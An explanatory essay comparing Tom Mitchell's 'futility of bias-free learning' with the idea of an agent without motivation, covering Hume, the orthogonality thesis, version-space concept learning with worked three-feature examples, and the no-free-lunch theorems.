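# The futility of bias-free learning as an analogy for motivation-free agency

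## The comparison and the terms it uses

In machine learning, an inductive bias is any basis for favouring one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the observed data. A program that fits a straight line through a scatter of points has such a bias because it excludes the countless wavy curves that pass just as close to the points. An unbiased learner would treat every generalisation consistent with its data as equally good. The phrase "the futility of bias-free learning" comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who proved that a simple learner of this kind has no basis for classifying anything it has not already seen.

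Some writers draw, or come close to drawing, a parallel conclusion about action. They consider a motivation-free agent, one that can perceive, reason and act but ranks no outcome above any other. They suggest that such an agent might know a great deal about what each possible action would bring about, yet have no basis for choosing one over another. On this view, a preference (a ranking of outcomes that guides what an agent does) plays the part in action that inductive bias plays in learning.

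### Two parallel arguments

The argument about learning has four steps.

1. A learner's data fit many generalisations, and these disagree about some case outside the data.
2. Fitting the data cannot favour one of these generalisations over another, because they all fit.
3. So the data alone favour no prediction about the new case.
4. A learner that has a ground for its prediction must therefore have some further basis for favouring one generalisation, which is an inductive bias.

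The argument about action copies its shape.

1. An agent's knowledge covers its situation and the results of each action open to it.
2. Knowing what an action would result in does not rank that result above or below any other.
3. So the facts alone favour no action.
4. An agent that has a ground for its action must therefore have something further that ranks the results, which is a preference.

Step 2 is more secure in the argument about learning, where it is close to a truism, since generalisations that all fit the data are by definition equal in that respect. In the argument about action, it is a disputed philosophical thesis. Its opponents hold that some facts, such as the fact that a child is drowning, count in favour of an action by themselves.

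Both conclusions are also about grounds, so neither argument rules out a learner that prints an answer for no reason or an agent that moves for no reason. Getting from "has no ground for acting" to "does not act" takes the extra premise that the system produces an output only when it has a ground for one. Whether that premise holds depends on how the system works.

### Hume's version of each half

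David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, anticipated both arguments, the first with his problem of induction. He asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because similar-looking loaves have done so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument, this inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume allows only two kinds of reasoning that might establish this. Demonstrative reasoning can't, because it proves only what it would be contradictory to deny, and nature could change its course without contradiction. Reasoning from experience would be circular, because it already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

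People still make such inferences. Hume, in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, imagines someone with the strongest powers of reason who arrives suddenly in the world. At first the newcomer sees one event follow another and can infer nothing beyond what the senses and memory supply. After long experience, the same person sees a flame and at once expects heat, without having acquired any new argument for expecting it. Hume attributes the change to custom, or habit, which in modern terms is an inductive bias. As evidence that custom is not a kind of reasoning, he points out that people draw from a thousand instances a conclusion they would not draw from a single instance exactly like them. When people reason about circles, they conclude from one circle whatever they would conclude from all of them.

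The second precursor is in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, where the section *Of the influencing motives of the will* argues that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Abstract reasoning affects conduct only by serving an existing purpose, as when a merchant adds up an account to pay a debt. Reasoning about causes and effects does more, because a person who expects pain or pleasure from an object feels aversion or attraction towards it, and the feeling spreads to whatever the person learns through reasoning is connected with it. But the impulse starts with the feeling. If we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other gives us no reason to care about either. Facts can still end a desire that depended on a mistake. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad. Hume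 restated the point in his *Dissertation on the Passions*, writing that matters of fact that excite neither desire nor aversion are no motive to action, whether we know them or not.

Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that belief without desire cannot move anyone, but Sandis concludes in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* that Hume does not belong in the modern debates that use his name. His view of induction is also disputed. Most readers have taken him to argue that inductive inferences lack justification, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read him as doing cognitive psychology, describing which mental process produces the inferences. These readings correspond to two questions about an unbiased learner, namely what it would be entitled to predict and what it would in fact do.

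Hume came close to making this comparison. In the *Sceptical Solution* he compares the expectation of heat from a flame to the love we feel towards those who benefit us, and counts both among the natural instincts that no reasoning can produce or prevent. He adds that without custom there would be "an end at once of all action". This resembles the conclusion about motivation-free agents, but Hume's reason is different. A creature without custom may still have wants, but it cannot act on them because it has no idea what its movements will bring about. A missing inductive bias can therefore disable an agent whose preferences are intact, and any test of the analogy has to distinguish that failure from a lack of preferences.

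### How explicitly anyone draws the analogy

The full comparison seems to have no standard statement. Its parts appear in separate literatures on machine learning, the philosophy of action and artificial agents, and writers who combine them do so in passing.

The plainest remark about agents is a single sentence in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses machines that would acquire their values from their programmers or surroundings, and the risk that such a machine would use the values it already has to manipulate what it learns. He says that starting the machine with no values wouldn't solve this, because "a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything", including learning. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *The Blank Slate* but gives no argument of his own, and moves on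 to a formal model of agents that do have values.

Pinker argues against the doctrine that the human mind starts out empty and gets all its content from experience. *The Blank Slate* (Pinker, 2006), an essay drawn from the book of the same name, objects that "blank slates don't do anything". The line sounds like Armstrong's, but the passage that follows is mostly about learning. It says that infants need some concept of an enduring object, a sense of number and an instinct for language before experience can teach them much. An earlier lecture, *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine* (Pinker, 1999), covers both learning and motivation. Pinker points out there that a parrot and a child hear the same speech, but only the child learns a grammar, because only the child has the mental equipment to extract one. On the page before, he remarks that sorting experience into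 categories would be useless unless it served goals, which are set by motives such as hunger, fear and curiosity. He doesn't present the two points as one argument, and his claim that sorting without goals would be useless is weaker than a claim that it would be impossible.

Armstrong's "including learning" adds another dependence, because collecting data is an action and, on his view, requires a motive. Generalising from the data requires an inductive bias. A program that is given its data by someone else needs only the inductive bias.

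The closest thing to the whole analogy is *Created Already In Motion*, a blog essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008). It starts from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises, and accepts that if they are true the conclusion is true, but will not draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. Yudkowsky argues that the tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds the conclusion to its beliefs when the premises are among them. He then applies the same argument to action. Suppose a mind labels things to be done "fuzzle". The belief that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle will achieve nothing unless the mind also has a process that sends whatever has that label to its action system, and no further belief about fuzzleness can replace that process. An earlier essay in the series, *No Universally Compelling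 Arguments*, concludes that stripping every assumption and every prior out of a mind would leave a rock.

This is a good parallel between inference and action, but it differs from the numbered arguments on both sides. On the inference side, the tortoise lacks a rule of deduction, whereas the argument about learning concerns predictions that the data leave open. (Yudkowsky does discuss induction in *a priori*, which argues that Occam's razor, the rule of favouring simpler theories, cannot be justified without already using it.) On the action side, the process that sends fuzzle things to the action system need not rank anything. One commenter on *Created Already In Motion* noticed that, as the essay describes it, "fuzzle" fits whatever the system ends up choosing. Yudkowsky shows that a mind needs some built-in tendency to act, which leaves open whether that tendency has to be a preference.

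### Bias, preference and disposition

Inductive bias differs from both statistical bias and prejudice. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average result over many samples and the true value. A scale that reads two kilograms heavy is biased in this way. An estimator can be free of statistical bias and still have an inductive one. If two quantities have a straight-line relation, with errors that average out to zero, the usual fitting method gets the slope right on average, but considering only straight lines is still an inductive bias. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice, an unfair leaning for or against people. A learner can acquire a prejudice from its data or its assumptions, but an inductive bias such as "try short hypotheses first" need not wrong anyone.

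For action, the key distinction is between a preference and a disposition. A disposition is a built-in tendency to produce one output rather than another, whether or not the agent ranks the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows how easily the two are confused. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, which implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The usual fix is to define desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring the desired thing about. Someone who wants a mango will try the fridge and then, on finding it empty, the shop, but a stutter does not adjust to the speaker's beliefs in this way.

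The repair is imperfect. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes prone to serve that way without wanting to double-fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure or to judgements of goodness, and Galen Strawson thinks there could be creatures with desires and no tendency to act. Still, sensitivity to belief is a useful working test, and it improves on the looser one Armstrong adopts in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Under that test, which Armstrong himself calls somewhat informal, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a marble in a bowl would pass.

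Inductive bias is defined more broadly here than preference. Any basis for favouring one generalisation counts as an inductive bias, even the order in which a program happens to try its hypotheses, but a mere tendency to act does not count as a preference. Counting every tendency as a preference would make the definitions symmetrical, but "no action without preference" would then mean only that whatever acts has some tendency to act, and no case could count against it.

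Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a person with a desire aims to make the world match it. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in the shopping. Philosophers disagree about how to define the difference exactly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus. Some also argue for "besires", states of mind with both directions of fit. Even the rough contrast shows a difference between the two halves of the analogy. An inductive bias leads to predictions, so events can show that it was a bad one for the learner's world, but no event can show in the same way that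 a preference for tea over coffee was false.

### Intelligence without a goal

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence alone does not settle what an agent will do. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve the goal of counting grains of sand as well as any other. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

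The thesis that goals can vary this freely doesn't settle whether an agent could have no goal at all. Bostrom pictures a graph on which every point pairs some level of intelligence with some goal, and it is unclear whether "none" is a position on the goal axis. Armstrong, defending a narrower version of the thesis, writes in a footnote that "We need to assume it has goals, of course." His definition of artificial intelligence makes the assumption hard to avoid, because it refers to an ability to achieve goals in varied situations. But an agent can have an ability without using it. A route planner is able to plan routes even before anyone enters a destination, so an agent might be intelligent in Armstrong's sense and have no goal for the moment.

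Hume's claim about reason matters most for the goalless agent. Bostrom notes that the thesis can draw support from Hume without depending on him. He argues that even if certain beliefs could motivate by themselves, an agent with strong enough standing desires could still pursue any goal, because those desires would override the beliefs. A motivation-free agent has no standing desires, so if any belief can motivate by itself, no desire would override it in this agent.

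Armchair argument can show what an agent without motivation would lack, but what the agent would do depends on how it is built. The same is true of a learner without bias. Either might have a tie-breaking rule, which settles the output when evidence or preferences leave several options level. The rule might be to draw at random or to take the first item on a list. For any actual learner or agent, the practical question is therefore whether it stops, guesses, picks at random or follows a default once its bias or motivation is gone.

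## A concept learner that rules nothing out

Tom Mitchell's argument about unbiased learners, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980), concerns programs that learn a concept from examples. A teacher describes some objects or situations, which Mitchell calls instances, and labels each one positive if it belongs to the concept and negative if it doesn't. A generalisation is a rule that labels every possible instance, including those the teacher has not shown. The program has to find the generalisation that the teacher has in mind.

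Three years earlier, *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) had described a method that keeps every generalisation that fits the examples seen so far, instead of choosing one. The version space is the set of these generalisations, limited to those the program can express, and each new example removes the ones that misclassify it. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. In the 1980 paper, he considers what happens when a program can express every possible generalisation.

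### Eight instances and three examples

Suppose three yes-or-no features describe each instance, so there are eight possible instances, from 000 to 111. A generalisation labels each instance positive or negative, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible generalisations. The teacher labels 110 and 111 positive and 010 negative.

An unbiased learner starts with all 256 possible concepts. Each example fixes one label and halves the number of concepts that remain, so 32 are left after three examples. These 32 cover every possible labeling of the five unseen instances (000, 001, 011, 100 and 101). For each unseen instance, 16 concepts label it positive and 16 label it negative.

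The surviving generalisations always split evenly on an unseen instance. For each survivor that labels 000 positive, another generalisation agrees with it everywhere except on 000. That one must also have survived, because the teacher has not yet labelled 000. The survivors therefore form pairs that give 000 opposite labels, and the same reasoning applies to any unseen instance and any set of examples. Even after the teacher had labelled seven of the eight instances, two generalisations would remain, and they would disagree about the eighth.

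A learner that considers only conjunctions starts with 28 candidates. A conjunction can require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, which gives 27, and one more is satisfied by no instance. Since 110 and 111 are both positive, the right conjunction must ignore the third feature and can't require either of the others to be 0. That leaves four candidates. The negative example 010 rules out "second feature is 1" and the conjunction that requires nothing, which leaves "first feature is 1" and "first and second features are 1".

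| Unseen instance | Unbiased learner (32 left) | "First feature is 1" | "First and second features are 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 16 to 16 | negative | negative |
| 001 | 16 to 16 | negative | negative |
| 011 | 16 to 16 | negative | negative |
| 100 | 16 to 16 | positive | negative |
| 101 | 16 to 16 | positive | negative |

The two conjunctions give the same label to three of the five unseen instances. A label for 100 would eliminate one conjunction, and the other would then determine the label of 101. The same label would reduce the unbiased learner's 32 generalisations to 16, eight of which would still label 101 positive. Mitchell's 1997 textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, recommends that a learner able to choose its own examples ask about instances that split the version space in half, as a good player does in Twenty Questions. Every question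 the unbiased learner could ask meets that standard, yet it has to ask about all five instances.

### How much a conjunctive learner assumes

Restricting a learner to conjunctions rules out nearly every subset of the instances before any data arrive. In Mitchell's illustration, which has five features, only about one subset in ten million can be expressed as a conjunction. (If the features are binary, there are 243 satisfiable conjunctions and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets, so the ratio is closer to one in eighteen million.) A larger example in Mitchell's textbook uses six attributes to describe the days on which someone enjoys a sport. There are 96 possible days and 2⁹⁶ subsets of them, of which the conjunctive language can represent 973.

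An assumption this strong can easily be false. Suppose the teacher's concept is "the first two features are equal", which fits all three examples. Then 000 and 001 are positive, but both surviving conjunctions label them negative. The learner would be unanimous and wrong, and nothing would reveal the mistake until the teacher labelled one of these instances and the version space became empty. (Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed that a program should extend its own language when it can't express the concept.)

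Whether a rule is a conjunction also depends on the choice of features. *Limitations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, redescribes the same eight instances with three new features. The first is 1 when an odd number of the old features are 1, the second when the first two old features differ, and the third when the last two differ. The positive examples 110 and 111 become 001 and 100, and the negative example 010 becomes 111. The only conjunction of new features that fits all three examples is "the second new feature is 0", which means that the first two old features are equal. A learner that considers only conjunctions of the new features therefore labels the instances whose old features are 000 and 001 positive, whereas one that considers only conjunctions of the old features labels them negative after seeing the same examples.

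Defining the new features in terms of the old is complicated, but defining the old in terms of the new is equally complicated, so this doesn't show that the old features are simpler. *Limitations* accepts this dependence on language on the grounds that languages evolved to be useful and that people often represent data in ways that make learning work. That is a reasonable defence of ordinary descriptions, but it relies on facts about people and their world that are not in the three examples.

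### Abstaining and tying

A program that holds several generalisations needs a rule for combining them into one answer. Mitchell considers two rules. One labels an instance only when every generalisation in the version space agrees, and the other takes a vote. In one of the textbook's examples, two of the six surviving generalisations label a new day positive and four label it negative. A vote gives "negative", with limited confidence, and the unanimity rule gives no answer.

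If the unbiased learner requires unanimity, it abstains on every instance it has not seen, so it does no better than a program that stores its examples and looks them up. If it votes, it ties on every unseen instance. A programmer can add a tie-breaking rule, such as tossing a coin or always printing "negative", so that the learner still gives an answer, but that answer is arbitrary.

An unbiased learner that must never be wrong can do no better than abstain on every unseen instance. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) reports El-Yaniv and Wiener's result that a learner that answers only when certain to be correct can answer most often by doing so whenever all the hypotheses in its version space agree. The result assumes that the learner can express the correct generalisation. The unbiased learner meets this condition because it can express every generalisation,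 but the hypotheses in its version space never all agree about an unseen instance.

The unanimity rule is still in use, and a recent version shows how much its answers depend on the assumption behind it. In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) applies the rule to image classifiers that represent each image as a point in a mathematical space. The method assumes a limit, L, on how much a classifier's margin (the lead of one class's score over the best of the others) can change per unit of distance. If a labelled image has a margin of at least m, it provides evidence only about images within a distance of m/L. The method labels an image when every classifier that respects the limit and the known labels agrees, and otherwise abstains. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two standard image collections, a small number of labels let the method label a non-trivial share of the remaining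 images. Raising L weakens the assumption but shrinks the distance m/L. With no limit, a labelled image would provide no evidence about images at any other point, however close. Khosravani also notes that the method guarantees agreement, and that further conditions are needed before agreement implies a correct label.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested the other option, guessing. It used seven binary features, which give 128 instances, and 64 of these formed the training set. About 2 × 10¹⁹ generalisations fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other 64 instances.

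The same study compared this learner with neural networks large enough to express every generalisation of the 128 instances. Such a network rules nothing out, so it might seem to be an unbiased learner too. Yet when the target was simple, the networks predicted unseen instances well. The reason is that a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and training preserves this tendency. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the tendency by widening the spread of the starting weights, predictions on simple targets became much worse. Even the weakened network was strongly biased, since they estimate that it gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did poorly. (Averaged over all possible targets, they would do no better than the random learner, by the no-free-lunch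 theorems.)

A learner that can express every generalisation may still be biased. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes a restriction bias, which excludes some generalisations, from a "preference bias", which ranks them. Programs that learn decision trees, for example, can represent any labelling of binary instances but favour those with small trees. This kind of preference ranks hypotheses and doesn't involve wanting, whereas the preferences in the analogy rank outcomes.

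Interpreting a vote share as a probability requires assuming that all the generalisations were equally probable to begin with, as Mitchell's textbook notes. Treating all 256 as equally probable amounts to believing that a separate fair coin toss fixed each instance's label, in which case one label could never be evidence about another. That belief is substantive and usually implausible. The unanimity rule does not require it, so it is the cleaner test of what a learner can get from data alone, and under that rule the unbiased learner learns nothing about new instances.

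### Inductive bias as a missing premise

The broad definition of inductive bias comes from the 1980 paper. The 1997 textbook gives a more formal one. Let D be the training data, x a new instance and L(x, D) the label that the learner gives it. The learner's inductive bias is any minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every target concept, every set of training data and every new instance,

B, D and x together entail L(x, D).

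The bias is thus whatever extra premises would turn each of the learner's predictions into a deduction. Yudkowsky's example in *Inductive Bias* is someone who has seen one white swan. They can't deduce that the next will be white, but could if they added the premise that all swans are the same colour.

The conjunctive learner that answers only when its remaining hypotheses agree assumes that the target concept is a conjunction. If it is, it must be one of the two conjunctions that fit the examples. Both label 000 negative, so the target does too. They disagree on 100, so its label can't be deduced and the learner gives no answer. The deduction doesn't establish that the target is a conjunction, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

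Mitchell's textbook uses the definition to rank three programs by the strength of their bias. A rote learner stores its examples, labels nothing else and has no inductive bias. The unanimous version-space learner assumes that the target is among the generalisations it can express. A program called Find-S adopts the most specific generalisation that fits its examples. In the three-feature case that is "first and second features are 1", so Find-S labels all five unseen instances negative. Its additional bias is the assumption that every instance is negative unless its other information implies otherwise.

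Find-S contains no statement of this assumption. According to the textbook, a learner's bias may be only implicit in its code and, in a sense, exist only "in the eye of us beholders". So if the unbiased learner resolves its ties by always printing "negative", an observer can describe that default as an assumption, and the learner is no longer unbiased. A learner can stay unbiased by abstaining or tossing a coin, since no set of assumptions about the target concept entails the result of the toss. An agent with no preferences, by contrast, could have a fixed habit of turning left, which would be a disposition but not a preference.

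### The biases Mitchell thought justifiable

Mitchell argued that a learner needs some bias, then went through the kinds he thought a programmer could justify. One is factual knowledge of the subject. Gordon and desJardins (1995) give an example in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A learner sees that a small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. If it describes blocks by size and colour, it will predict that a small blue sphere stays put. If it describes them by shape, it will predict that the sphere rolls off. Both descriptions fit the data, but a learner that knows shape determines stability can select the right one. Gordon and desJardins prefer not to call such knowledge a bias because, in their view, it only helps to select one. The disagreement is mostly about the word, since either way the learner relies on something beyond its examples.

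Knowing the source of the examples can also justify a bias. A human teacher usually chooses examples that make a point. In the three-feature case, the positive instances 110 and 111 differ only in the third feature, which suggests that this feature is irrelevant. The positive 110 and the negative 010 differ only in the first, which suggests that the first feature determines the label. A learner that assumed the teacher had chosen well might settle on "first feature is 1", though other rules also fit the labels. Mitchell also allowed a bias towards simple and general rules, and one based on analogy with concepts the program had already learned successfully.

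The remaining item on his list is the intended use of what the program learns, and it bears most directly on the comparison with action. Mitchell argued that if wrongly labelling an instance positive would do much more harm than wrongly labelling it negative, the program should favour the more specific of the generalisations that fit the data. Suppose the instances are mushrooms and "positive" means edible. The conjunctive learner has two rules left. Someone worried about poison should want it to adopt "first and second features are 1", which rejects 100 and 101. Someone who is starving, and for whom a missed meal is the greater danger, should want "first feature is 1", which accepts both. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the choice between the rules depends on which error would be more harmful.

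Later experiments supported this. *Inductive Policy* (Provost and Buchanan, 1992) showed that a learning program could give up some accuracy for safety when some errors were more serious than others. A longer paper, *Inductive Policy: The Pragmatics of Bias Selection* (Provost and Buchanan, 1995), reported that different trade-offs between accuracy and the seriousness of errors produced different sets of rules from the same data.

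Assigning losses to errors can break the unbiased learner's ties. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom carries a loss of 100 and passing up an edible one carries a loss of 1. If the learner treats its 16-to-16 split as even odds, labelling an unseen mushroom edible has an expected loss of 50, and labelling it poisonous has an expected loss of 0.5. It should therefore label all five unseen mushrooms poisonous. If it may also abstain, at a loss of 0.2 (for the trouble of asking an expert, say), it should abstain. So the choice between abstaining and answering can also depend on a preference.

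In this way a preference can serve as an inductive bias. It meets the 1980 definition because it is a basis, other than consistency with the data, for choosing one generalisation over another. It fits the 1997 definition less comfortably. An observer who reconstructed the program's assumptions from its answers would conclude that it assumed unseen mushrooms were poisonous, when its user only thought poisoning worse than hunger. The user has a good reason to treat each new mushroom as poisonous, but no more reason than before to believe that it is. The ranking of outcomes also belongs to the user, since the program needs only the two numbers or a built-in leaning towards specific rules.

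A preference used this way is a poor substitute for an assumption about mushrooms. The unbiased learner is equally unsure about all five, so the costs lead it to the same answer for each, and changing the costs would not help it tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous one.

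## A search method judged over every possible target

Mitchell's argument concerns a learner that rules nothing out. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which cover every learner, biased or not. The theorems show that all methods have the same average success over all possible problems when each problem counts equally.

In 1994, Schaffer presented one version as a "conservation law", which says that whatever a learner gains over chance on some classification problems, it loses on the others. David Wolpert's 1996 theorem is more general because it lets chance play a part in both the learner and the target. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready extended the result to search, in which a program looks for a good option instead of predicting a label. The theorems about learning count only cases outside the training data, because a program can get the training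 cases right just by storing them.

### Two unseen labels

A small case is enough to prove the result about learning. In this case, the teacher has labelled six of the same eight instances as before, all except 100 and 101, and only 110 and 111 were labelled positive. The two missing labels can be filled in four ways. The rules "first feature is 1" and "first and second features are 1" both fit all six examples, but the first labels both remaining instances positive and the second labels both negative. The table shows the share of the two missing labels that each rule gets wrong, and the same for a third predictor that labels 100 positive and 101 negative.

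| True labels of 100 and 101 | "First feature is 1" | "First and second features are 1" | Positive, then negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, positive | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| positive, negative | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| negative, positive | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| negative, negative | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Average** | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Every other predictor has the same average error. Whatever label it gives to 100, two of the four completions agree and two disagree, so its average error on that instance is one half. The same is true of 101. A predictor that tosses a coin for each label also averages one half, because every result of the tosses matches some fixed pair of predictions with that average.

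Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n instances, k possible labels and m labelled examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ generalisations fit the examples. Exactly one in k of these gives an unseen instance any particular label, so every prediction about that instance is right in one case out of k. In their illustration, a function takes each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and the examples are 4, 8 and 11, each of which goes to itself. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, which is true of one in 19 of these functions.

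Researchers often describe the theorems as a mathematical version of Hume's argument about induction. Lauc (2018) argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* that they correspond instead to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman pointed out that past observations always fit several patterns, which continue differently. Someone who knew that the future would resemble the past would still have to decide in which respect.

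The tie also depends on how mistakes are scored. Every wrong label counts equally in the table, and Wolpert's theorem requires a similar condition. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, explains that each possible loss must arise equally often for every prediction. The mushroom example breaks this condition because eating a poisonous mushroom is far worse than passing up an edible one. Averaged over all completions, always answering "poisonous" therefore beats always answering "edible".

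### From predicting to searching

In Wolpert and Macready's theorem, an objective function assigns a value to every point in a search space, as a map might give a height for every location. A search method evaluates one point at a time, using the values found so far to choose the next. Averaged over all objective functions, every method does equally well on any measure that depends only on the values found. As before, this is because the functions that match any set of observed values assign each possible value equally often to any unvisited point, so no next step is better than another on average.

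In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) gives two consequences of the theorems. The first is that a program that heads downhill is no better on average at finding low points than one that heads uphill. The second is about cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, which holds back part of the data and adopts the learner that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation adopts the learner that predicts it worst, yet the two methods do equally well on new cases when averaged over all targets. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no scientist would choose it. He concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

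Two methods can tie on average even if one wins far more often. One could beat the other by a single point on 99 problems and lose by 99 points on the hundredth.

### Bias as success above chance

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, took up Mitchell's phrase and tried to measure how much bias a method needs. Their framework describes a search problem by three things:

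- a finite set of options, Ω
- a target set, T, which contains the k options that count as successes
- an information resource, F, which gives the method its starting information and evaluates the options it tries.

At each step, the method uses its history to assign a probability to every option. It then draws one option and adds that option's evaluation to the history. The method's score, q(T, F), is the probability of drawing a target, averaged over the steps and over the ways the search might go. Training a classifier fits this description if the options are all possible labellings, the targets are the sufficiently accurate labellings and the information is the training data.

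Let D be the distribution from which the information comes, and let p = k/|Ω| be the success rate of drawing options uniformly at random. Then

Bias(D, T) = (average of q(T, F) over D) − p.

Bias in this sense is success above chance, for a given target and source of information. An inductive bias, by contrast, need not help.

Theorem 1 limits how often information can be very helpful. For any success rate q_min above zero,

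Pr(q(T, F) ≥ q_min) ≤ (p + Bias(D, T)) / q_min.

Suppose there are 1,000 options and 10 targets, so p is 0.01. With zero bias, the probability of receiving information that gives at least a 50% chance of success per query is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. With a bias of 0.2, the limit rises to 0.21/0.5, or 42%. The proof uses only the fact that p plus the bias is the method's average success rate. In the zero-bias case, if the probability were above 2%, those cases alone would push the average above 1%. The probability can also be well below the limit. It would be zero for a method with a bias of 0.2 that had a 21% success rate whatever information it received.

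For a larger example, Montañez and colleagues take 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, of which 2¹⁰ are accurate enough to be targets. The same calculation gives an unbiased method a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁹ of receiving data that raise its success rate to one half. (They describe the targets as labellings with less than 10% error. For 100 instances there are really about 2⁴¹ of these, which makes the limit about 2⁻⁵⁸.)

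A method's biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero (Theorem 2). For example, a method that always queries option 7 out of the 1,000 has a bias of 0.99 towards each ten-option target that includes option 7, and −0.01 towards each of the others. One in every hundred ten-option targets includes option 7, so the total is zero. The general proof works the same way. Each option belongs to the same number of targets, so moving probability from one option to another raises the score on some targets by exactly as much as it lowers the score on others.

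Montañez and colleagues prove in Theorem 4, which they call the futility of bias-free search, that a method with zero bias towards a target has a success rate of p. This follows almost immediately from the definition, under which average success is bias plus p. Harvey Mudd College's *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019), a summary of the work for general readers, describes bias as how much more likely an algorithm is to find an acceptable model than someone picking at random. Under that description the theorem amounts to a tautology, since having zero bias already means doing no better than random picking.

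The theorem therefore gives less support to Mitchell's conclusion than its name suggests. A highly structured method can have zero bias towards a particular target. Suppose a method draws only from the first 100 of the 1,000 options. If exactly one of the target's ten options is among those 100, the method's success rate is 1%, the same as chance. Its bias towards the target is therefore zero, even though it rules out nine-tenths of the options in advance.

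A method can also have zero bias towards every target without behaving randomly. Suppose each piece of information names one option, every option is equally likely to be named, and the method always queries the named option. Its average success is 1% for any ten targets, so its bias is always zero. But it follows a fixed rule, and it always succeeds when the information names one of the targets, which happens one time in a hundred.

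### The goal that the theorems take for granted

All these results start from a standard of success that somebody has supplied. Wolpert's search theorem takes the performance measure as given, and heading downhill is good only for someone who wants low points. Montañez and colleagues make the target set part of the problem. Their opening example is a shopper who could either take any ten bananas from the shelf or skip the underripe and overripe ones. Only the second method is biased, but the shopper wants good bananas in both cases. A shopper who takes any ten still has a reason to look for good bananas but lacks a method for finding them.

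Removing a bias therefore has a different effect from removing a goal. A searcher that loses a helpful bias but keeps its target drops to the chance rate, which is 1% in the example with 1,000 options. A motivation-free agent has no target, so it has no success rate to calculate. The theorems can't show that its actions would be futile, because an action is futile only if it fails to achieve a goal.

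The theorems also don't imply that an unbiased system would stop. The framework makes every search method draw an option at every step, so a method with zero bias makes as many queries as a biased one. Even uniform random sampling, the benchmark for zero bias, is a way of acting. The theorems are about how good a system's guesses are, given that its design makes it guess.

An observer can apply a target to a system that has none. A machine that always presses button 7 beats chance on every target set that includes button 7, whether or not it wants anything. In fact, any method that favours some options on average will beat chance on some target of each size smaller than the whole set. Success above chance is therefore weak evidence of a preference, especially if the observer chose the target after watching the machine. (A separate no-free-lunch theorem concerns inferring preferences from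 behaviour.)

### Why count every problem equally?

Critics accept the proofs but object to the uniform average, which gives every possible problem the same weight. With equal weights, the labels behave like independent coin tosses, as they did for the 256 generalisations, so examples provide no evidence about new cases and all learners tie. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter make this objection in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) report a similar objection from Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that learning is impossible by definition in such a world.

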